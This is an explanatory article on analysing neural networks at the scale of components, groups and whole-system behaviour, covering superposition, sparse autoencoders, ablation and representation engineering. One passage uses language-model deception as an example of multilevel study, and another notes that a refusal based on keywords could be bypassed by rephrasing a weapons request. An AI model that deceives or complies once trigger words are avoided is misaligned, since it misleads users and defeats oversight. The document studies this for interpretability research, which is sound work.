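# Analysing large neural networks at several scales, from components to groups to whole-system behaviour

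## Components, groups and whole-system behaviour

A large neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training on data, rather than a programmer, sets its constants, called parameters or weights, and the networks that produce text have billions of them. Researchers can describe such a network by its smallest working parts, by groups of parts that act together, or by what the whole network does when it runs. In much of the research on the inner workings of language models, they try to get from one of these descriptions to another.

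### How a transformer produces the next word

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. "She ate an" is typically three tokens, while a rare word may be split into several.

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation in this order:

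1. The model looks up a fixed list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This is the token's embedding.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.
3. A last step, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, the next-token distribution.

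Software then picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and early layers influence later ones only through it.

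The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head carries information between positions in the text by taking a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions and adding it to the running total at the current one. Without heads, a model could predict the next token only from the current token. It might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", an example Elhage and colleagues give, and in "She ate an" it could favour words that often follow "an". It could not use "ate" to favour words for food, because "ate" is one position back and only attention can bring that information forward.

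The MLP works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. A neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the simplest version, the ReLU, negative sums become zero and positive sums stay as they are. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron's output weights define a fixed direction, which the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the running total. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, which Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

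### Three organisational scales

A component is the smallest unit in an analysis. The analyst chooses whether it is a neuron, an attention head, a feature (explained below) or a piece of the weights. A group is any set of components that a procedure has put together, also called a "community" or "parcel" in some papers. A group counts as a module only once someone has intervened on it inside the running network and shown that it acts as a unit for some function.

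System-level behaviour is what the whole network does, measured from its outputs. Common measures are the loss (how poorly the predicted probabilities match real text), accuracy on a task, and the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines). The organisational scale of a description is the size of the unit it uses, from a component to a group to the whole network.

In a simplified example, a language model is given the text "She ate an ...", and a neuron in a middle layer activates strongly at "an". Its output weights raise the scores of "apple", "egg" and "orange", but also those of "idea" and "engine". This component-level description is exact, but one neuron's effect may be far too small to determine the next word.

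At the scale of groups, several neurons in different layers together raise the scores of words that begin with a vowel above the rest, as Shilov and colleagues found for a group of six neurons in Llama. Other components respond to "ate" by raising the scores of things people eat. At the scale of the whole system, the model gives "apple" the highest probability and writes it. An observer at this scale can count grammatical continuations over thousands of prompts without looking at any neurons.

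Each step from components to groups to whole-system behaviour loses detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the trade-off in an image classifier, where tens of thousands of neurons are too many for a person to read, but any grouping of them discards information. Researchers disagree about which scale deserves the most effort.

In this example, the dependence between article and noun can run in either direction. If a person typed "an", the model has to find a noun to fit, but if the model wrote "an" itself, it may have selected the noun first. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal activity for "accountant" before the model had produced any article. Where "an" was correct, setting such activity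 to zero lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying it by five raised that probability in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", the more common form. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that the model anticipates the coming word and fits the article to its sound. A group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" therefore covers only one direction of the dependence.

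### Parameter count and Marr's levels

In most writing about AI, "scale" means the number of parameters, as it does in Hanna and Ameisen's study of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Organisational scale is the level at which a network is described, from components to groups to the whole system. One can describe even a tiny network by its overall behaviour, or a huge one by its neurons. A larger parameter count usually means more components to sort through, but it does not change what a component or a group is.

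The organisational scales can also be mistaken for an older set of distinctions. David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, held that a full account of an information-processing system answers three questions: what the system computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical material carries out the computation. The confusion comes from assuming that behaviour answers the first question, groups the second and neurons the third.

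The questions of what is computed, by what procedure and in what material apply at every scale, so each scale can't be assigned just one of them. The single neuron in the example computes, roughly, whether the current token is the article "an". Its procedure is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, and its material is a graphics processor and its memory. The whole model computes a continuation that English grammar allows. It could do so by at least two procedures, either raising the score of every vowel-initial word once "an" is there, or selecting a noun early and then an article to match. Either procedure could run on different chips. Knowing the behaviour therefore doesn't determine the procedure, and moving from a neuron to a group of neurons doesn't by itself move the analysis from material to procedure.

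### Features, and why one neuron may serve several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to write. Some of what a network represents may not fit on a line. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that some models represent the days of the week on a circle, although a circle can also arise from several one-dimensional features squeezed together.

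Neurons often respond to more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

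Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, which can be illustrated with two of the properties just named. Suppose a network has only one number to record both "Korean text" and "HTTP request", and each property occurs independently in 1 input in 100. Korean text adds 1 to the number, and an HTTP request subtracts 1. A ReLU applied to the number then recovers the first property, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only on the 1 input in 10,000 where both occur, because they cancel to zero and both look absent.

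The expected squared error, summed over the two properties, is 0.0002. If the network had recorded Korean text perfectly and always treated HTTP requests as absent, the error would have been 0.01, fifty times as large. An error this low requires the nonlinearity, because the best linear readout of that number explains only half the variance of each property, no matter how rare the two are.

Sharing dimensions between features is useful when the features are rarely active, and networks can learn to do this in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear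 slightly active too.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. But the clearest demonstrations come from toy networks, where the experimenter chose the features and can count them. How far these results carry over to large models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests.

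A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. If two features lie at right angles in a space of two neurons and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron that is either on or off, and face four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although the network has stored no extra features. According to Shi and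 colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that cut across neurons, an analyst needs a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, each activation vector x becomes a sum

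x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f says how active that direction is on this input. An encoder, one linear map followed by a ReLU, computes the f values. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the f values, and the penalty drives most of them to zero.

The dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, so recovering the f values means working out a long list of numbers from a shorter one. This is impossible in general, but feasible when nearly all the f values are zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, used 8 billion activation vectors, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in most detail. Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*, mentions separate features for DNA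 sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. An observer looking at neurons one at a time would miss most of these features.

A dictionary entry is still only an estimate of something the network represents. The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary, and a good score does not guarantee that training found anything. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which some autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

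### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to learn what a component contributes: they remove its contribution and observe the output. The network's computation still needs a value for an ablated neuron's activation, so researchers substitute another value, usually chosen in one of three ways. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at the end of "She ate an" and an average activation of 2 over ordinary text.

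Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to 0. Shilov and colleagues use this method. But 0 may be an unusual value for this neuron, in which case the later layers receive a total unlike any they received in training. Part of the damage may come from that unusual total rather than from the loss of what the neuron carried.

Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, 2, which keeps the neuron's typical contribution and removes only what is specific to this sentence. The average can also be unnatural, because a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value it never takes.

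The last option is to run the network on another input and copy the neuron's activation from that run, which many papers call patching or resampling. The neuron really takes this value, but the result depends on the input it came from. If the source is "She ate a", the experiment tests what the difference between "a" and "an" contributes. Anything the neuron carries about eating stays in place, because both sentences contain "ate". A source sentence about the weather would remove the information about eating too.

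Ablating a group means replacing the activations of all its members in the same run.

### Measuring the change with KL divergence

After an ablation there are two next-token distributions, one from the intact network and one from the altered network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the first lies from the second. For an intact distribution P and an altered distribution Q it is

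D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the intact model gives "apple" probability 0.9 and "orange" 0.1, and after the ablation each has 0.5. The divergence is the sum of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.529 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 instead. Shilov and colleagues measure from the intact distribution to the altered one, so tokens to which the intact model gave high probability carry the most weight.

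The divergence alone doesn't show which words became more likely. A different ablation might raise the probability of "banana", which the intact model almost never predicts after "an", to 0.31 and shrink "apple" and "orange" in proportion, to about 0.62 and 0.07. The divergence would again be about 0.37 nats. In the first case the model still writes correct English every time, but after this ablation it would write "She ate an banana" nearly one time in three. Someone who wants to know whether the ablated neurons were involved in grammar therefore needs to look at the words as well as the divergence.

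## Why use more than one scale

A network's architecture and weights determine the probabilities it gives for any text. A description of its groups of components or its overall behaviour adds no further information, so it is useful only if it is easier to work with and still accurate enough. The question of whether complex systems allow such descriptions is older than neural networks, and discussions of it usually start with an argument by Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving.

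### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, though not negligibly, between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within a room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

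Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough, so a building with 30 cubicles in three rooms needs three readings instead of 30. Simon also describes the building with a matrix whose entries give the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. With the cubicles sorted by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε.

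To apply this to a neural network, researchers must find such blocks among its components. They first need a measure of interaction, such as how much ablating one neuron changes another's activation. The links between blocks must also be weak in total as well as individually. Suppose a neuron receives an influence of 0.1 from each of 100 neurons in its own group and 0.0001 from each of 400,000 others. If all the influences have the same sign, the group contributes 10 and the other neurons contribute 40. If the signs of the influences from outside the group are random, they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.06.

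The rest of the network should also affect the group only through a summary, as a neighbouring room matters only through its average temperature. For example, a group that promotes words that start with a vowel might depend only on whether the current token is "an". If so, replacing the activations outside the group with others that encode the same answer should leave the group's output unchanged.

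All this is less likely to hold for transformers than for the building, because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, which gives each group a possible link to every later one. Simon had to loosen his definition for a similar case in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy.

Nonlinearity is another difficulty, which *Simon on complexity* (2013) also raises. The building's heat coefficients are constants, but a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its summed input is negative, so the link between two neurons can be zero in one sentence and strong in the next. Blocks found when the network processes news articles may not exist when it processes computer code. The mathematical result behind Simon's two properties also concerns systems that settle over time. A transformer goes through its layers once per token without settling, so the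 result doesn't directly apply, and only the looser idea carries over.

Simon had a reason to expect near-decomposability in nature. He imagines two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 0.01 each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex forms that evolve would therefore tend to consist of stable subassemblies. Training a network is different because it adjusts all the weights together in small steps, and a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training pauses, so there is little reason to expect near-decomposability in a language model on the basis of Simon's argument.

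Finding some groups in a network does not show that the rest of it divides into groups. Simon acknowledges that we may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack such a structure. For the same reason, researchers who look for groups could mostly see the parts of a network that happen to divide into them.

### The case from neuroscience

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses neuroscience to argue for studying networks at several scales. Neuroscientists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map by itself did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The comparison is loose, since anyone with an artificial network's weights can compute its outputs exactly. Still, a list of billions of weights does about as little to explain those outputs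 as the wiring map does to explain the worm's behaviour.

One reason to use more than one scale is that findings at one scale limit what can be true at another. Deception by language models is an example. A study of behaviour would define what counts as deception, then measure how often it occurs as prompts and training vary. A study of representations would look for layers where the activations separate deceptive answers from honest ones, and test whether one procedure or several produce the deceptive ones. A study of components would trace the circuits, the connected components that carry out each procedure. If the study of representations found two procedures, disabling the circuit for one would leave the other in place, and an engineer who had studied only that circuit would not know the other existed.

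He et al. propose this programme but don't carry it out. They use Marr's levels of analysis rather than organisational scales, and they place both single attention heads and whole circuits at the level of implementation. Their argument is therefore a good reason to study behaviour and internals together, but it doesn't by itself establish the need for a scale of groups between single components and whole-system behaviour.

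Component-level work can mislead because a component's role may change from task to task. Networks can also "self-repair", meaning that other components make up for one that an experimenter has removed, so a small effect from an ablation doesn't prove that the component contributed nothing.

### When a coarse description is worth having

People writing about language models often use "emergence" to mean that an ability appears suddenly as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They say that such a jump is not enough to claim emergence, and that the claim requires at minimum a coarse-graining, which replaces many fine-grained variables with fewer summary variables. The shorter description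 must still predict the system.

Describing a liquid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, and adding details about individual molecules would barely improve the prediction.

In a language model, six neurons that together promote words starting with a vowel might be summarised by a single number, the strength of their combined effect. This summary is adequate only if it predicts the next-token distribution nearly as well as the six activations do, which researchers can test formally. The label "grammar neurons" is short but predicts very little. A summary must also be simpler than what it replaces, so giving the six activations new names would not count, even though they would still predict perfectly.

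Krakauer and colleagues expect the test to be harder for trained networks than for liquids. The molecules in a liquid are alike and follow simple rules, so large-scale regularities arise without anyone arranging them. Training, by contrast, sets each of a network's weights individually, using vast amounts of structured text. In the extreme case, a network could match every regularity in its data separately without forming any summary variables. They conclude that a network's behaviour can't show whether it has a coarse internal organisation, so researchers have to look inside it.

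Krakauer and colleagues' candidate for a positive case is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it has an internal representation of the board, which is a compact summary of a long list of moves. But another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses the board representation to choose legal moves. Since this question is open even for a network trained on a board game, claims about summary variables in large language models need at least as much checking.

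### Top-down and bottom-up

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs from its components and their connections, usually working from the bottom up. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the bottom is the wrong place to start, noting that meteorologists don't track molecules and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also doubt that anyone could compress the terabytes of weights in an advanced model into a paragraph a person can understand. If that were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller.

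The essay supports this with results from past methods. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but it responded to quite different sentences when researchers switched datasets. The essay also cites DeepMind's decision to give less priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

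Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons as its unit of analysis. In a common version, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as honesty, and averages the differences between their activations to get a direction. The researcher can then monitor how far new activations extend along that direction, or add a multiple of it while the model runs to strengthen the property. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to a "Hopfieldian" view of the brain, in which cognition comes from the activity of whole populations of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and harder to attack, though their own group did much of that work.

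Some proponents of this approach see a strong argument for it in the fact that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. They infer that individual components reveal much less than the organisation between them. This inference is shaky because deleting a layer removes only its own term from the residual stream and leaves all the others, even if the later ones change somewhat. Spare capacity, or the self-repair that He and colleagues describe, would also produce the same result. Layer removal shows that many components are dispensable for common behaviour, but a few components could still be decisive for a particular behaviour.

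The bottom-up reply starts from the limits of testing. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all, so a system can pass every test and still fail on something new. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that responded to both images and written words, and this finding made it easy to explain the failure and predict it in other images.

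A high-level description can hide a weakness in a model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that a purely behavioural account gives two models the same explanation if they compute the same function by different mechanisms. This would not affect predictions if the models agreed on every input, but testing shows only that they agree on the inputs tried. For example, one model might refuse requests for weapons because it represents their purpose, and another because it detects a few words. Both would refuse requests containing those words, but the second might comply with a request that avoided them.

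The CLIP case supports a division of labour in which researchers use knowledge of components to choose which rare inputs to try, then use behavioural tests to measure the damage. It doesn't prove that bottom-up work catches failures in general, because it is only one case and anyone who had thought of sticking labels on fruit could have found the problem without knowing anything about neurons. Also, Kästner and Crook criticise testing and methods that explain single decisions, rather than representation engineering.

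Representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability overlap. A direction for honesty is the same kind of object as a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers representation engineering as part of the field. They differ mainly in where the search begins. Representation engineering usually begins with a concept the researcher names, which makes it quick, but it won't find concepts nobody thought to name.

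### Lost edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott make another good point against mechanistic explanations. Compressing a model loses its edge cases, the unusual inputs where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

This objection also applies to top-down methods, probably more strongly. A direction for honesty summarises everything billions of weights do about honesty in a few thousand numbers, which is a more drastic compression than most circuit diagrams. If 1 request in 10,000 is a dangerous edge case, a summary can be wrong about every dangerous request and still agree with the model 99.99% of the time.

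A defender could answer that representation engineering aims to control the model rather than explain it. An intervention on a direction acts on every input, including unforeseen ones, so it might prevent a failure that no one could have predicted. This is a real advantage, but someone still has to test whether the intervention works on rare inputs. The essay's proposal to assess a model's compliance directly at the level of representations leaves the problem of choosing which inputs to test.

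In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) show how to look for this kind of loss. They split classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several classes, into parts. They compared the parts' combined answer with the original's on inputs near a decision boundary, where a slight change to the input would change the class. They found these inputs by looking for near-ties between the top scores. They also required the parts to be smaller than the original and to overlap little, since otherwise a full copy of the network would pass.

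Language transformers mostly kept their behaviour near the boundaries, but vision models often did not. Lee and colleagues stress that a split network can match the original's accuracy on a test set and still behave differently near the boundaries. They tested classifiers, so the good result for language may not extend to models that generate free text.

### Networks without clean intermediate units

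Bottom-up and top-down approaches both assume that a network has intermediate units worth finding. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly state the bottom-up version, the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Representation engineering, which is top-down, similarly assumes that a concept such as honesty corresponds to one stable pattern. Training rewards only good outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that either assumption is true.

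*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural parts such as neurons, attention heads or layers, but other units might exist. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence for one kind, in which the network multiplies a vector for a content (a "filler", such as "apple") with a vector for its place in a structure (a "role", such as the thing eaten). An analyst who assumed that neurons were the basic units could miss these products. The paper warns that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong units, and that even supposedly assumption-free methods assume some kind of unit.

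*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two tasks that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. Their score rises with harm to the intended task and falls with harm to the other.

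In networks that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, splitting the neurons into parts gave a score of 0.00. Rotating the activation space, so that each part was a set of directions spanning multiple neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. An analyst who looked only at neurons would have concluded that these networks had no separable parts.

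The result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. A more flexible search is more likely to find a separation by chance, although Saha and colleagues guard against this by testing on data they had not used for the search. For large vision and language models, they mainly measured which inputs lay close together in each set of directions. This shows what information the directions hold, but it is weaker evidence about how the network uses that information.

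Some networks may have no usable groups of components for some behaviours. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the pessimistic view that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complex to use. No experiment has yet ruled this out for the largest models. Analysts can at best treat the existence of groups as a hypothesis about one network and one behaviour, test it, and accept a negative result.

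### Choosing a scale

A workable rule is to use the coarsest description that is accurate enough to answer the question, on the inputs the question is about. The analyst has to decide how much error is acceptable before seeing the result, because almost any description looks adequate to someone who sets the standard afterwards.

Whole-system behaviour is usually enough to estimate how often something happens. If a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without writing "an" before a consonant, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of that error is below about 1 in 1,000. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million prompts without an error. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so it doesn't hold for a user who searches for failures.

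*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) makes a similar division, with prompting better for mapping the range of a model's behaviour and mechanistic work better for detecting small differences in how models process the same task. An analyst who wants to change one behaviour without changing others needs to work with groups of components, and must measure the error on those other behaviours as well as on the target. If a group's effect varies widely between inputs that its description doesn't distinguish, the description is too coarse, and the analyst should split the group or study single components.

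When a single rare failure would be unacceptable, the analyst needs a limit on how much the discarded detail could change the output, rather than an average error. This condition is called separation of scales. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to develop such limits with renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for replacing fine variables with coarser ones while tracking which details still matter. Their paper is a research agenda, and they warn that a scale that fits badly with the network's interactions can produce a description as cryptic as the original. Without such a limit for the network in question, a coarse description can help the analyst decide which rare inputs to test, but it can't justify skipping the tests.

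## Choosing components and measuring what each contributes

To find groups, an analyst first needs a list of components, and the choice of component limits what the search can find. Researchers mostly choose among neurons, attention heads, sparse-autoencoder features and pieces of the weights. They compare these units by estimating how much each component contributes to an output.

### Attribution scores

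The most direct way to measure a component's contribution is to ablate it and run the network again. This takes one run per component per prompt, or about 138 million runs for the roughly 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and 300 prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) aims to reduce the number of runs. According to *AtP* (2024), state-of-the-art models may have billions of components to test.

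An attribution score estimates the effect from a gradient instead. The analyst first picks one number to stand for the output, often the logit difference, which is the score of the correct next token minus the score of a wrong one. The gradient is the rate at which this number changes when the component's activation changes slightly. The estimate is

attribution score = activation × gradient

For a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is the predicted drop in the output if the activation is set to zero, assuming the gradient stays at 0.3 as the activation falls from 2 to 0.

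Attribution patching applies the same idea to patching from another input:

estimated change = (activation on the other input − activation on this input) × gradient

If the neuron's activation is 2 at the end of "She ate an" and 0.5 at the end of "She ate a", the estimated change is (0.5 − 2) × 0.3 = −0.45.

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many components there are. For 300 pairs, that is 900 passes instead of 138 million.

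### Neurons

Neurons take no extra work to obtain because the network already contains them, and together they reproduce the MLP exactly. Researchers turned to other units mainly because many neurons are polysemantic, but two studies from 2026 suggest that the switch was partly a mistake.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement. A prompt such as "The athlete that the managers like" calls for "does" rather than "do", while the paired prompt, "The athletes that the managers like", calls for the reverse. The researchers used 300 such pairs for each of four sentence types to score the components, and 40 further pairs for testing. They kept the highest-scoring components, set all others to their average activations, and measured how much of the logit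 difference remained. They also ablated the selected components to see whether the difference disappeared.

With about 200 neurons, both results were nearly perfect, and the circuits were about as small as those made of features. A neuron at two positions in the sentence counts twice.

Part of the improvement came from changing what counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, where the output weights have already mixed the activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

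The rest came from replacing integrated gradients, the usual attribution method, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between two activations (the researchers used ten), while RelP needs only one backward pass. RelP makes the network linear by holding certain quantities, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values on the current input, and then takes the gradient. The researchers used this simplified network only to rank components, and ran the tests on the original.

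Arora and colleagues also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" cluster did not alter its top answer. For most of their 50 questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, a problem that researchers try to address by searching automatically for communities of neurons.

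The evidence for neurons is weaker for rare, specific concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. One test replaced the MLPs in Google's Gemma 3 4B with either transcoders or only the most active neurons in each layer. The neurons did badly until the researchers trained a linear correction for the neurons' output. With the correction, they preserved the next-token distribution better than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLPs' output vectors more accurately, so some of what the transcoders captured had little effect on the model's predictions.

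Many transcoder features were also near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these accounted for over half of all feature activations. But transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best feature and the best neuron and checked the text that activated each most strongly. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for features and in almost none for neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker ones were harder.

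When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, none of which was specific to the colour. The transcoder had features that isolated the colour by combining two to four neurons. An analyst who starts from neurons can still recover such a concept, but only by grouping them.

Another way to handle polysemantic neurons is to split their weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives a number for every token. They observed that neurons with one coherent meaning produce numbers with high kurtosis: a few are extreme and most are close to the average. Their method searches for directions with this property, without running the model on any text.

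### Attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. This is few enough that an analyst can ablate each one and measure its effect exactly without much compute. Only heads move information between positions, so an analysis of how "ate" affects the word after "She ate an" has to include them.

A study limited to neurons can miss part of this step. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has on where a head attends. If a neuron at "ate" mattered only because it drew a later head's attention to that word, its score would be zero.

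Heads are a coarse unit of analysis. Each head in Llama passes on 128 numbers per position, which leaves room for many features, and ablating the head removes them all together. If the output changes, the analyst knows that the head carried something important but not what it was. Patching from a closely matched input, such as "She ate a", narrows the possibilities.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and feature splitting

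Sparse autoencoders take more work to use than neurons or heads, because researchers must train a dictionary for each place in the network they want to study. But they can find a concept that is spread across several neurons. Their reconstruction is imperfect, so an analysis that uses their features must also include an error term that nobody can interpret.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for "scientist", while a larger one has separate features for Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Charles Darwin. This is called feature splitting.

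The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a small dictionary represents a mention of Einstein with three features, "scientist", "German-born" and "famous", each with an activation of 1. The penalty depends on the sum of the activations, which is 3. If the three directions are at right angles and have length one, a single "Einstein" direction of length one can produce the same vector with an activation of √3, about 1.73. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours an "Einstein" feature when the dictionary has room for one, even if the network itself uses the three separate properties.

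In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a set of smallest possible units. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the directions in another's dictionary. These directions often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so the larger dictionary's features weren't the smallest possible units. Smaller dictionaries were also incomplete. They suggest either looking for a different method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

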